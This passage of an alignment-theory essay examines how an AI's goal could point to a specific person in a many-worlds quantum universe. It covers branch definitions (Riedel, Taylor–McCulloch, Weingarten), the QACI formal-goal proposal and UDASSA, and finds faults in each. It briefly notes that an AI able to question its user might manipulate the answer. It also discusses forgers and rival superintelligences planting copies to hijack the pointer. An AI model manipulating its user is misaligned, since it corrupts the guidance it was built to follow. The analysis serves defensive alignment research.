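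The result depends on the property changing slowly. When Strasberg and colleagues made the interaction ten times stronger, energy moved between the bodies too quickly to count as a slow property. For histories with three or more times, the average exponent fell to around 0.15. The worst-case exponent for histories with five times was close to zero, so there may have been no exponential suppression.

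This is good evidence that nearly classical histories appear without anyone choosing an environment, at least in one small model. Applying the result to lamps and people is an extrapolation, but they are so many orders of magnitude larger than the model that even a much smaller exponent would be enough.

It does not give the script a unique output. Strasberg and colleagues describe an extended region of acceptable sets and argue that this is an advantage, because two people who read a display from slightly different angles never observe exactly the same property but should still agree about what it shows. Strange sets, such as the one defined by whether the universe is in exactly its present state, stop being consistent as soon as the starting state or the timing changes slightly. Strasberg and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous proof that most unwanted sets are this fragile.

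### Facts recorded in many places

Facts that people can agree on usually leave traces in more than one place. The light near the east wall, the light near the west wall, Ada's eyes and the logbook all hold information about the color of the lamp. Physicists use the name quantum Darwinism for the process that spreads many copies of such information through the surroundings. Riedel (2017), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, uses these copies to define branches. Write Πᵢ(F) for the operation of keeping only the part of the state in which a measurement on region F would give result i. Two separate regions F and F′ record the same fact if, for every result i,

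Πᵢ(F) |ψ⟩ = Πᵢ(F′) |ψ⟩

The part that remains is the branch for result i, and it is the same whichever record we use.

Two records are not enough to single out one way of splitting a quantum state into branches. Suppose two particles, each with basic states |0⟩ and |1⟩, are together in the state |00⟩ + |11⟩ (omitting constant factors). If |+⟩ is the sum of |0⟩ and |1⟩ and |−⟩ is their difference, the same state can be written as |++⟩ + |−−⟩. The particles match in both 0/1 and +/−, which are incompatible properties, so there are two equally good ways to split the state. A third particle removes this ambiguity. The state |000⟩ + |111⟩ can be rewritten as |+++⟩ + |+−−⟩ + |−+−⟩ + |−−+⟩, so the three particles still match in 0/1 but no longer always match in +/−.

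Adding more copies of a record does not always help. The Shor code, a state from quantum error correction, is an example. We can picture its particles in a rectangular grid, where every row holds a record of one fact and every column holds a record of a second, incompatible fact. A larger grid has more records of both facts, but every row still crosses every column.

Riedel's theorem excludes such arrangements. One fact pair-covers another if it has two records that together overlap every record of the other fact. If no fact in a collection pair-covers another, there is exactly one way to divide the state so that all the facts have definite values in each branch. The proof depends on being able to switch between records. Measurements in different places give the same result in either order. Suppose the facts are the color of the lamp and whether it rained that morning. For any two records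 of the color, some record of the rain lies outside both, so the order in which we sort by color and by rain doesn't matter.

Using the theorem requires knowing which facts belong in the collection, and Riedel gives a rule for checking each fact separately. Given a fixed length ℓ, the rule accepts a fact if at least three regions record it, each small enough to fit inside a sphere of radius ℓ and each at least ℓ from the others. All facts that pass are compatible. Riedel half-seriously suggests setting ℓ to 20 centimetres, which would select the facts that several human brains could record. The lamp passes easily, since a laboratory measurement leaves millions of records.

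Nelson and Riedel tried this approach on a model of the early universe, in which a single field starts in its vacuum state while space first expands at an accelerating rate and then slows down. Earlier studies had assumed that long ripples in the field were the system and short ripples the environment. Nelson and Riedel assumed only that locations in space have a special status, and found that short ripples in many separate regions came to hold records of the long ones, which essentially rules out an incompatible way of dividing the state.

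Of the procedures so far, this one comes closest to a script that needs no human guidance, but it has gaps. Riedel had not shown that the division survives small errors in the records, and the theory does not explain the length ℓ. Without some length, incompatible information can always be hidden at much smaller or larger scales. Riedel's 2025 paper adds that the branches probably do not form a tree in time.

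The length ℓ would affect how many branches the rule gives for Ada. Suppose a quantum event tips her towards one of two decisions, and for a moment only her brain holds a record of which. If ℓ is 20 centimetres, there are not yet three records far enough apart, so the rule gives one branch, in which Ada is undecided between two states of mind. It gives two branches once her face, her voice or the air around her holds a record.

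### Easy to tell apart and hard to recombine

Two more recent definitions use quantum complexity. The complexity of an operation is the smallest number of gates needed to carry it out, where a gate is an elementary step that acts on only one or two particles. In *Wavefunction branching*, Taylor and McCulloch (2023) treat two parts of a state as branches if telling them apart takes few gates and making them interfere takes many.

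They measure each difficulty with a formula. For two parts |a⟩ and |b⟩, the distinguishing complexity C_D is the number of gates in the smallest circuit U for which

|⟨a|U|a⟩ − ⟨b|U|b⟩| ≥ 2Δ

and the interference complexity C_I is the number in the smallest circuit for which

|⟨a|U|b⟩| + |⟨b|U|a⟩| ≥ 2Δ

The number Δ, between 0 and 1, is the required accuracy. A circuit that satisfies the first inequality perfectly could leave |a⟩ alone and reverse the sign of |b⟩. One that satisfies the second perfectly swaps |a⟩ and |b⟩. The second inequality uses swapping because Scott Aaronson, Yosi Atia and Leonard Susskind had already proved that detecting interference between two states takes essentially as many gates as swapping them. A division is good if C_I − C_D is much larger than 1 for every pair of branches, even when C_I is calculated for a very poor swap (Δ close to 0) and C_D for nearly perfect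 discrimination (Δ close to 1).

A GHZ state, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, shows how this works. It consists of N particles that are either all in state 0 or all in state 1:

√0.9 |000…0⟩ + √0.1 |111…1⟩

Looking at one particle is enough to tell the two parts apart. A single gate that reverses the sign of state 1 on the first particle gives ⟨a|U|a⟩ = 1 and ⟨b|U|b⟩ = −1. The difference is 2, so C_D = 1.

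To swap the parts, a circuit has to flip every particle. If it leaves even one alone, that particle is in state 0 in one part and state 1 in the other. Those two states have zero overlap, so the left-hand side of the second inequality is zero. A gate can act on two particles at once, so C_I is N/2. With a thousand particles, C_I − C_D is 500 − 1 = 499, so the two parts are good branches.

Dividing the same state into the sum and difference of the two parts, as with |P⟩ and |M⟩, reverses the two complexities. Telling the new parts apart takes 500 gates and swapping them takes one, so C_I − C_D is −499. The definition therefore excludes the division that put both Adas in each term, without referring to lamps or people.

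Taylor and McCulloch consider the GHZ state a borderline case, because flipping particles one by one is so simple that some measures of complexity would not count it. If one part is |000…0⟩ and the other is a completely random state, the number of gates needed to swap them grows exponentially with N, but measuring a few particles is still enough to tell them apart. A room full of air that has reacted to a lamp is probably somewhere between these two cases.

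Good branches should also last. According to a conjecture called the second law of quantum complexity, complexity almost always increases until it is exponentially large in the size of the system. Taylor and McCulloch argue that C_I then grows at least as fast as C_D. Conserved quantities help because two states with very different energies remain easy to tell apart however much their other details scramble. The exception is an experimenter who constantly corrects errors and has nearly perfect control, but even that experimenter fails when C_I is exponentially larger than C_D.

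The definition's weakness is that it allows one state to have several good but incompatible divisions. Taylor and McCulloch give an example with two entangled particles. One stays in a sealed box while the other interacts with its surroundings until all its information is thoroughly scrambled. Splitting the state by whether the boxed particle is 0 or 1 gives good branches, and so does splitting it by whether that particle is plus or minus. Riedel finds it disconcerting that the branches are not even approximately unique.

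This ambiguity is less serious for Ada than it sounds. It arises because nothing outside the box holds a readable copy of either fact, whereas the color of the lamp has many readable copies. Telling |P⟩ from |M⟩ would also take a circuit that could turn one Ada and her surroundings into the other. A designer could combine the two approaches and accept only good branches that differ in some fact with three separate records. No source shows whether that combination always gives a unique answer.

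### Minimizing a cost

Weingarten's definition does give a unique answer, apart from exceptional states. It assigns a cost to every possible division and selects the cheapest. If the branches are ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, with Born weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the cost is

Q = Σ wᵢ C(ψᵢ)² − b Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ

C(ψᵢ) is the complexity of a branch, which here means the least effort needed to produce it from an unentangled state using interactions between neighboring points in space. The first sum is the average squared complexity of the branches. The second is the entropy of their weights, which rises as the state divides into more branches. Splitting a complicated state into simple pieces reduces the first sum and increases the second, and the constant b sets how much the second counts relative to the first.

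A branch therefore splits in two when the average squared complexity drops by more than b times the entropy of the split. For Ada's weights, that entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325, so the drop has to exceed 0.325b. An even split would need a drop of more than 0.693b. Weingarten argues from the second law of complexity that splits almost never reverse. In this proposal only one branch is the real world, chosen at random with the Born weights as probabilities, but one can use the formula for dividing the state without accepting that.

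Weingarten applies the definition to a relative of the GHZ state, in which many particles are all in the first of m equally weighted arrangements, or all in the second, and so on. Each particle's wavefunction fills a region of volume V. When m is greater than four, the squared complexity of the undivided state is at least c₀²mV, where c₀ is a fixed number. After a complete split, each piece has zero complexity, leaving only the entropy term, b ln m. Splitting therefore gives the lower total once c₀²mV exceeds b ln m. Small entangled systems stay whole, and those spread over a volume much larger than b split.

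The constant b thus has the units of a volume and marks the boundary between quantum and classical behavior. If b were extremely small, the rule would cut atoms into unrecognizable fragments, and if b were extremely large, the rule would leave everything in one branch. No ordinary physical measurement can determine b, because the division has no effect on how the state evolves. Weingarten proposes finding the value that makes the branches match the world as human observers see it. A designer who relied on this would be using human experience to set the rule meant to locate a human.

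Branching has no effect on the evolution, so it need not prevent interference. Weingarten expects even an isolated proton, which contains three quarks, to branch eventually as its wavefunction spreads, but still to produce the usual interference pattern when it passes through two slits. Such branches would not meet Riedel's requirement that interference be infeasible.

Riedel credits Weingarten with an exact answer to the original question, up to one free parameter, but doubts that it is the correct one. Interference fades smoothly in most models of decoherence, so defining branches by minimizing a quantity may impose a sharp division on a gradual process. Changing b does not seem to simply merge branches or divide them further, as one might expect. Weingarten's branches also probably cannot contain correlations over distances much longer than the length corresponding to b, which Riedel thinks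 may conflict with long-baseline interferometry, where instruments far apart detect interference.

Both definitions rely on quantum complexity, which is generally infeasible to calculate. This is a serious problem for physicists who hope to use branches in simulations, but it matters less for a pointer, because an AI can reason about a definition it cannot evaluate, as with Christiano's hypothetical person. The GHZ calculation, for example, required only the observation that an untouched particle ruins the swap, not a search through all possible circuits. Rough bounds should be enough when the branches are as different as Ada's two lives. For branches that are more alike, the AI would have to use approximations, and Riedel leaves open whether the two definitions can give dramatically different branches for the same state.

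### How exact an edge does a pointer need?

Wallace would say that it is a mistake to look for an exact definition. Branches are patterns in the quantum state, as storms are patterns in the air, and meteorologists can count storms without a rule that assigns every molecule to a storm. *Spacetime in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes Wallace as saying that "we have no need (as well as no hope!)" of the precision that Kent and others demand. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how many lamps there are during the very short time when one pattern becomes two. Riedel cites Wallace's *Everett and Structure* (2003) among the arguments that a procedure is unnecessary or impossible, but finds the position unsatisfying. According to *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* (2024), the philosopher Tim Maudlin has also criticized the fuzziness of such worlds.

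Wallace's reply concerns what physics needs to explain the everyday world. None of these works covers whether his reply also suits a goal that an AI will act on, but that seems to depend on how the branches are used in the goal.

In many cases the vagueness is harmless. The lamp decoheres too quickly for anybody's values to change in the meantime. A goal that weighs the two Adas by Born weight is also safe from small errors. If every outcome scores between 0 and 10, moving a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ from one Ada to the other changes the average by at most 10⁻³⁹. (With no limit on the scores, even an error this small could matter.)

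Such a goal also doesn't depend on how finely the script divides the state. If every gust of wind near the forest station produces new branches, the Ada who saw green becomes a million Adas, but their weights still add up to 0.9. *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* mentions a dispute over whether the whole world branches at once or only the region that an event has affected. If an atom decays on the Moon, there are either two identical Adas immediately or one Ada until some effect of the decay reaches her. Her total weight and what she wants are the same either way. A goal that counted each copy equally would be affected, which is part of why counting branches fails.

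Some rules that seem sensible are much more fragile. Suppose the designer tells the AI to serve the Ada in the heaviest branch. At noon this is the Ada who saw green. Then a disturbance at the forest station divides her branch into a hundred, each with a weight of 0.009, before anything similar divides the red branch. The red branch, at 0.1, is now the heaviest, so the AI switches to serving the Ada who saw red, although neither woman has changed. Under a slightly coarser definition of branches, the disturbance would not have counted as a division and the green branch would still be the heaviest.

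A minimum weight causes similar trouble. One reason to want a minimum is that very light branches may not be properly separate. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) argues against Wallace that tiny branches suffer significant interference from much larger ones. In the lamp example, the overlap after a thousand molecules is about 0.00004. The interference term between the green branch and a branch of weight 10⁻¹⁰ could then be as large as 2 × 0.949 × 0.00001 × 0.00004, or nearly 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is several times the weight of the smaller branch. Ten thousand molecules reduce the overlap to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so only branches lighter than roughly 10⁻⁸⁷ have this problem, but some branches will always be light enough to have it.

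But if the designer excludes all branches below some weight, ordinary events will keep splitting branches until the people in them fall below the limit. The same paper raises the question of what happens to a world just above such a cutoff when a measurement splits it. If the limit is one in a billion, the red branch, which starts with a weight of 0.1, needs only 27 even splits before every Ada in it is below the limit. The AI would then stop serving them, even though none of them would have noticed any change.

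Dowker and Kent's incompatible sets affect the choice between using Ada's values at a fixed moment and following them as she changes. If two sets agree about everything up to now, a snapshot of Ada from last year is the same in both. To follow her as she changes, the AI needs the set in which the world stays nearly classical, because she may not exist in the other set's future. Restricting the AI to slow and coarse properties should exclude that other set, if Strasberg and colleagues are right that such sets are fragile.

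Vagueness about when the split happens was harmless in the case of the lamp, but it is more serious when the event that divides Ada happens inside her. Suppose a designer asks for Ada "just before the split", and the split begins with a chance event in a nerve cell. One definition may place the split at that event, and another at the moment she announces her decision. She may have changed her mind about something important in between. The designer can avoid this problem by giving a date and time well before the event, which means the same thing under either definition.

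## Finding the person through recorded data

After the quantum state is divided into branches, Ada still has to be found within them. One way to find her is to look for a computer file that she handled. A file is easier to specify than a person because it is an exact string of bits, and nobody has an exact description of a person. Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a proposal by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the alignment group Orthogonal, uses this approach. According to *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, data with a causal link to a human is an easier target than diamond, which a designer would first have to define in terms of physics. The drawback is that this human gets the power to decide what the AI pursues.

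Suppose a user named Ada has her laptop fill a file with a very long random string at nine one morning, and she opens it at once. The contents look random, so she does nothing, as agreed. If the file had held a readable question, she would have spent about a week on it and saved her answer in a second file. The AI's goal depends on what that answer would have been. The AI starts up later and works out the answer as well as it can without asking her. In a companion dialogue, Leake explains that an AI that could question its user might manipulate the user into giving whatever answer made its job easiest, but it cannot affect a week that ended before it existed.

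Ada's task is to give a rule that scores the AI's possible actions. She can reply with a formula that sends a new question and her notes to herself at nine o'clock on the same morning. The final answer can then draw on a long chain of hypothetical weeks.

### World-states and their weights

All of this has to be expressed in mathematics that refers to Ada's laptop without naming it. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson begin with a set of world-states, each a complete description of a universe at one moment. They expect individual world-states in a quantum universe to correspond to branches.

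A universal quantum Turing machine generates the world-states. An ordinary Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of zeros and ones and changes them by fixed rules. A universal one can run any program given the right starting tape, and a quantum one can be in a superposition of many tapes. A world-state consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the head's internal state. Since the machine is universal, some starting tape will make it run the physics of our universe.

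Call the starting world-state α, and let s(n, ω) be the squared size of the amplitude of world-state ω after n steps. The weight of ω in the universe that grows from α is proportional to

Σ s(n, ω) / (n + 1)²

with the sum running over all n. QACI therefore has the Born rule built in. It squares the amplitudes by definition and does not try to explain why anyone should.

The factor (n + 1)² makes later moments count for less, so that the weights add up to a finite total. Halving the weight at every step would also give a finite total, but a world-state a million steps from the start would then have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead of about 10⁻¹². Leake holds that anything exponentially unlikely should count as not existing, and picks the square as a simple way to avoid exponentially small weights.

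The machine is quantum for the same reason. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum universe. For a thousand particles with two states each, it would have to write down 2¹⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes, and the result would have a weight of at most about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Another reason to prefer the quantum machine, which Leake does not mention, is that an ordinary computer's tape listing every amplitude would contain every branch, so a single world-state would hold both Adas.

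Even on the quantum machine, a world-state is only one exact pattern of zeros and ones, whereas the branch with the green lamp is a sum over a vast number of patterns that differ in where the air molecules are. If the tape records particle positions, each pattern at least has a lamp of definite color. But a program could instead store the state in terms of |P⟩ and |M⟩, the combinations that mix green and red, and then a pattern could contain both Adas again. QACI favors simple programs, and no one has shown that the simplest program for our physics uses a basis that keeps the two Adas in separate patterns.

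### Taking one string out and putting another in

QACI locates a string, which Leake and Persson call a blob, with a pair of programs. The extractor f takes a world-state and returns the string b together with τ, a record of everything else in the world. The inserter g takes a string and τ and builds a world-state from them. The pair has to work for every string b″ of the same length as b:

f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ)

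A pair that passes this test can replace the random contents of Ada's file with a question and change nothing else in the world.

Countless pairs pass, and many of them do something silly, so the formalization weighs them. For a given pair and a world-state ω that contains the string, the weight is

simplicity of (f, g) × weight of ω × average of [shared past of ω and g(b′, τ) / running time of f and g]

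where the average is over all possible replacement strings b′.

The simplicity term gives shorter programs more weight. In Leake and Persson's example, a program of L bits that runs for n steps contributes 1/(2ᴸ(n + 1))², so each extra bit divides the weight by four. They count only once any information that f and g share. They also let all the searches share a background string, which might describe how to read one laptop's memory out of the laws of physics. Each search then has to specify only a date and a range of memory. The running-time term penalizes slow programs, and the shared-past term penalizes pairs whose altered world has a different history from the real one.

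The extractor is a bridge rule in the sense used by *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which warns that translating a wavefunction into something like a camera's pixels makes a hypothesis considerably longer. The same work considers a possible reply, that for a program learning to predict its inputs, the added length causes only a one-time loss of perhaps a kilobyte's worth of wrong predictions. This is less reassuring for QACI, because a pointer that has read the wrong file gets no feedback like the failed predictions that expose a wrong bridge rule.

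If several world-states contain the string, Leake and Persson want the earliest, because otherwise an AI that came to power later could fill the world with forged answer files. They describe each pair of programs as keeping only the matching world-states with the highest weight, which they intend to be the ones closest in time.

### Tying the question to the AI's own situation

A random file does not identify which universe the AI should search, so QACI adds two long observation strings, μ₁ from before the question file and μ₂ from between the question file and the AI's launch. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with the AI's code, an explanation of the plan, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. Leake would keep their contents out of the shared background string, because an extractor could otherwise return the observations as constants without finding them in the world.

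The search runs in this order:

1. Choose a starting world-state α and a background string.
2. Find a world-state that contains μ₁.
3. Find a world-state in its future that contains μ₂.
4. Find another in the future of μ₁ that contains the question file, and require μ₂ to be in the future of the question more than the reverse.
5. Replace the file's contents with the question.
6. Look for the answer file in the future of the altered world-state.

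The answer includes a signature, a code computed from the question and the answer together. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, or about 270 megabytes. Leake and Persson want a calculation that humans can do but that neither the AI nor an extractor has the resources to do. One option they mention is a calculation that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. Finally, QACI combines the scoring rules from all the locations it has found.

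Ada's interval starts at nine and lasts a week. The lamp lights at noon, so two Adas will answer a question that was put to one, which the designer may not want. A week is probably too short for the forest and the hospital to change her values much, and the designer could avoid this split by ending the interval at half past eleven. But any interval long enough for her to answer will include some branching.

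### Later, but not necessarily in the same branch

Steps 3, 4 and 6 depend on what "in the future of" means. Leake and Persson define how much ω₂ is in the future of ω₁ as a constant times

Σ s(n₁, ω₁) · s(n₁ + n₂, ω₂) / ((n₁ + 1)² (n₂ + 1)²)

summed over n₁ and n₂. They describe this as finding paths from α to ω₁, and then longer paths from α to ω₂. Both paths start at α, and nothing requires the longer one to pass through ω₁.

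If ω₁ is a world-state from the green branch at one o'clock and ω₂ is one from the red branch at two, neither grew out of the other, so the formula should give zero. Instead, it multiplies their weights and gives a positive number, because it measures whether ω₂ is later than ω₁, not whether ω₂ descends from ω₁. The measure of shared pasts uses the same formula, so it depends on times and weights and hardly at all on whether two world-states share a history.

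The signature solves part of the problem, because an answer to a different question has a different signature and the search in step 6 ignores it. But μ₂ can still be in the red branch while the question file is in the green one.

Starting the second path at ω₁ would fix the problem only if ω₁ were a branch in the sense of the previous section, and QACI has no procedure for finding branches. If the tape records positions, ω₁ gives every particle an exact position, so by the uncertainty principle each particle's momentum is completely uncertain. A world that started from such a state would fly apart instead of continuing Ada's afternoon.

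The rule about keeping the highest weight can also pick a less probable branch. Suppose the green branch, with a total weight of 0.9, consists of a million equally weighted world-states, and the red branch, with a total weight of 0.1, consists of a thousand. Each world-state then has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the green branch and 10⁻⁴ in the red branch. The rule picks red, although the Born rule favors green by nine to one.

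This gets worse over time because world-states keep dividing. The Earth sends more than 10⁴² infrared photons into space every week, and each of them can leave in many directions. Any single world-state at the end of Ada's week therefore has a vastly smaller weight than one at the beginning. If one Ada answers on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, almost all the weight goes to Tuesday's answer. An answer that nobody wrote would get even more weight. Memory chips can change by chance, so in some branches a correctly signed answer appears on the laptop a moment after the question. Even if each bit had only one chance in 10³⁰ of coming out right, the weight would be about 2 to the power of −2 × 10¹¹, which is still vastly larger than the weight of any single world-state a week later.

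The formula can also be read as making the choice separately for every possible τ, meaning every possible rest of the world. Nearly all matches then survive, and the total Born weights of the branches return, but only the factor (n₂ + 1)² protects against late forgeries. A forgery made two years after the question, instead of one week, has its weight divided by about 11,000. Each bit cut from the extractor multiplies the weight by four, so the forger can make up for that with an extractor only seven bits shorter.

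### What a string selects

Apart from these faults, there is the question of which branches contain a given file. Suppose Ada's file has k bits from a quantum random source, such as photons that either pass through a half-silvered mirror or bounce off it. All 2ᵏ possible strings then occur, each in branches with a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ. For ten bits, that is about 0.001. The question file has to be longer than the signature, so its string occurs in branches with a total weight below 10 to the power of −646 million. Leake and Persson hoped that our world-state would not have an exponentially small weight, but a file like this rules that out.

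A small weight is not a problem by itself, because rescaling removes it, but the AI cannot use a file's rarity to tell which Ada it has found. Suppose the laptop instead generates the file at one o'clock, after the lamp has lit. Any particular string then appears in both branches, with weight 0.9 × 2⁻ᵏ in the green branch and 0.1 × 2⁻ᵏ in the red one. Rescaling returns these weights to 0.9 and 0.1. A random file of any length is therefore no evidence about the lamp, while a note with the single word "red" is almost conclusive.

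By contrast, fixed text, such as a letter Ada saves at nine o'clock, is in all the branches that follow until somebody deletes it. It points to Ada before the split, as does a recording that ends before noon. Much of the data that looks random on a computer is closer to fixed text, because ordinary programs expand a short seed into as many bits as needed. A gigabyte generated from a 256-bit quantum seed occurs in branches with a total weight of 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the seed was fixed the day before, the gigabyte is in every branch that follows.

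The random file has one advantage over the letter at step 5. In some other branch the source produced the question's bits, so the altered world-state has an amplitude. A world-state that is identical except for different text in the letter may have no amplitude, and then the formula gives it no future to search for an answer.

Long random strings also protect less well against chance matches than one would expect. The odds that another computer holds the same string are negligible within a single branch, but not across all branches. If a million other computers fill files of the same length from quantum sources, each holds Ada's string in branches with a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the same weight as the intended match. Accidental matches then outweigh the intended one by a million to one, and lengthening the string reduces both equally.

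The observation strings can correct this if μ₂ includes the question file and records whose laptop it came from. In a branch where a stranger's computer produced the string by accident, no such μ₂ exists. A μ₂ that includes the laboratory's logbook would also settle the color of the lamp. Both corrections work only if the formula requires the question file and μ₂ to be in the same line of descent, which the published version does not.

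### Weighing observers by description length

A different way of pointing uses UDASSA instead of a file. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is a theory of what observers should expect to experience. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

The universal distribution gives each string a measure equal to the chance that a universal computer outputs it when fed random bits. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so a string whose shortest program is L bits long has a measure of roughly 2⁻ᴸ. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* applies this to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. It treats your present moment as a random choice from all such moments, weighted by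 their measure.

UDASSA could serve as a pointer that weights each copy of Ada by the length of the shortest program that outputs her state of mind, though it was not designed to specify an AI's goal. Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs like the one Christiano warned about, which compute a whole universe and then select one observer in it. The part that computes the universe is the same for both Adas, so any difference in their weights comes from the part that selects the observer.

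Description length reproduces the Born rule if the code was designed around Born weights, but other codes give other results. In Christiano's case, selecting a branch of weight *w* uses log₂(1/*w*) bits. Since a description of *L* bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, those bits contribute a factor of *w*.

| How the selector chooses a branch | Ada who saw green | Ada who saw red |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for every split | 1 bit, weight 0.5 | 1 bit, weight 0.5 |
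| In proportion to the amplitude | 0.42 bits, weight 0.75 | 2 bits, weight 0.25 |
| In proportion to the squared amplitude | 0.15 bits, weight 0.9 | 3.3 bits, weight 0.1 |

(No program is 0.15 bits long. The fractions make sense only when one code covers many splits together.)

In the discussion under Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), a commenter suggested that pointing to someone takes one more bit after a split than before it, and hoped that this would explain the Born rule. Without modification, this suggestion gives equal weights in the lamp example, as the table's top row shows.

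### What the Born rule would require

Christiano said he would tentatively reject this version of the theory if it could not yield the Born probabilities, even with some additional physics. He hoped that, once a program has described the whole quantum state, the number of ways to specify an observer-moment depends on the squared size of the part of the state that contains it. He thought this was essentially a geometric claim, easy to verify or refute for any particular way of picking out observer-moments. One would also have to rule out other efficient ways of specifying them.

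That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ada looks at 1,000 lamps like the first, and 900 are green. A selector that uses one bit per lamp needs 1,000 bits to find her, and one based on squared amplitudes needs about 469. To find a copy of her who saw 500 green lamps, the first selector still needs 1,000 bits, but the second needs about 1,737. The shortest program for this copy therefore uses one bit per lamp, which gives her far more weight than the Born rule does.

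Each such copy still has a tiny weight, but nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are about half green. Which group has more total weight depends on how long the instructions for each selector are. If the instructions for "one bit per lamp" were ten bits shorter than those for "squared amplitude", the half-green copies together would outweigh the 900-green ones by about a thousand to one. To get the Born rule, the instructions for the squared-amplitude selector have to be considerably shorter than those for any other selector.

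Nobody has compared these selectors, but there is some reason to think the one based on squared amplitudes might be the simplest. Unitary evolution keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes at 1, so a selector can use them directly as probabilities. The plain amplitudes add up to 1.26 for the lamp and to something else after the next split, so a selector based on them has to recalculate the total each time, although the extra instruction is short. A selector that uses one bit per split needs no amplitudes, but it does need a definition of a split, which the previous section showed is complicated.

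A person who has seen 900 green lamps has overwhelming evidence about which selector describes her own experience, because her record is 531 bits shorter under squared amplitudes than under one bit per lamp. A pointer that weighs every copy from outside has no such record unless the designer designs it to use the AI's record.

Randall (2014), a thesis that applies the same algorithmic approach to quantum probability, relies on Andrew Gleason's existing theorem for the Born rule instead of proving it. If the rule has to come from elsewhere, description length adds nothing to it. QACI explicitly puts the squared amplitudes in by hand. If it left the choice of branch to its simplicity term, which has a factor of four per bit, it would wrongly weight the two Adas 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

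Other features of UDASSA also disturb the weights. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and another commenter under Christiano's post objected that this freedom is enough to fit almost any laws of physics. The two Adas differ by only 3.2 bits, so even a small change of language could reverse their order. According to the wiki page, someone near an easily described landmark also takes fewer bits to locate, and a person's measure would change during a walk in the park. If the forest station took ten more bits to specify than the hospital, the Ada who saw red would have over a hundred times the weight of the Ada who saw green.

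Simple histories also gain weight. One commenter asked whether Christiano should expect ten heads in a row more often than one time in 1,024. Christiano replied that the probability might be slightly higher, but that ordinary induction with a preference for simplicity has the same feature. The effect is larger for a thousand lamps. The Born weight of "always green" is 2⁻¹⁵², but if 30 bits are enough to express it, weighting by description length gives that Ada 2⁻³⁰. That weight is still small enough to ignore in an average, as long as no outcome can be valued at more than a billion times another.

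Dai gave up UDASSA in favor of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies and does not require a probability that an observer is in one place or another.

### Wrong files and planted copies

Leake divides the ways of finding the wrong string into naive and adversarial. In a naive mistake, the extractor reads a meaningless pattern, such as a string that formed by chance in drifting matter. Leake hopes the scoring rules from such patterns are noise and the real answers outweigh them.

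A preference for short programs may not be enough to ensure this. An extractor could read any k bits, such as those on a blank disk, and apply a stored list of corrections that turns them into Ada's string. The matching inserter applies the corrections in reverse, so the pair passes the test. The list adds k bits to the program, but this fake extractor works in every branch that has a blank disk, while a genuine one works only in branches of weight 2⁻ᵏ. If each added bit halved a program's weight, as in UDASSA, the two extractors would score about equally. QACI's example divides the weight by four for each bit, which favors the genuine extractor by a factor of 2ᵏ. Leake's stated aim was for a string's complexity to be found in the world rather than stored in the extractor, and for quantum-random strings, whether that happens depends entirely on the size of the penalty per bit.

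Wrong locations also still count when nobody there is ready to answer. Leake and Persson rescale the answers found from each question location to a total of 1, so that a hard question does not count against the place where Ada received it. In a quantum universe, some branch contains a signed answer by accident, and the rescaling gives these accidental answers full weight wherever there is no real answer.

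Adversarial mistakes are more worrying. Christiano's warning about simulators applies to files too, since a simulation of Ada's laptop contains a copy of her file. Leake expects the threat to come mostly from alien superintelligences and from AIs on Earth, including ones QACI itself might produce. Preferring early matches helps against AIs that appear later, but not against forgers in a distant galaxy, because a world-state covers the whole universe at one moment.

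Leake asks whether many worlds would let such forgers reproduce any string at all, and requests help from someone who knows more physics. It seems that they could reproduce a quantum-random string. A forger who has never heard of Ada can fill a billion files with quantum-random bits. Together, the files contain her string in branches with a total weight of a billion times 2⁻ᵏ, which is a billion times the weight of the branches in which her own laptop produced it. The forger can also put these files where a short program will find them. To capture the whole search, the forger would have to guess the observation strings too. A copy of Wikipedia is very hard to guess, even though its grammar makes it partly predictable, but a forger with a good predictor of human text would have a better chance than one who guesses at random. Leake suggests that letting the observations refer to the live internet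 instead of a stored copy might help, though this would create other security problems.

UDASSA is more directly vulnerable to copying because, as Finney notes, even exact copies count. Someone who makes a thousand copies of one Ada's state of mind, each as easy to find as the original, raises the measure of that state about a thousandfold, which is more than enough to reverse a ratio of nine to one. *Algorithmic Idealism*, a later theory built on similar mathematics, claims that an observer should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain (a brain that forms by chance out of disorder), however many of them exist. That is advice about what an observer should expect next, but a designer still has to keep the pointer away from planted copies, whatever those copies expect.

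As of 2026, QACI is only a specification. It needs an AI that only searches for the action that scores highest under a mathematical definition, and developers do not build today's leading systems that way. The computationally demanding signature function has no exact definition, and Leake also lists the possible launch of a dangerous AI during one of the hypothetical weeks as an unsolved problem. After publishing the formalization, Leake considered a simpler version that drops the random file and identifies the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. This would tie the search to the AI's own branch, where only one Ada is at the keyboard, but the designer would then need a way to recognize a person, not just a file, in the physics of the world-model.

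## Finding the person as a running program

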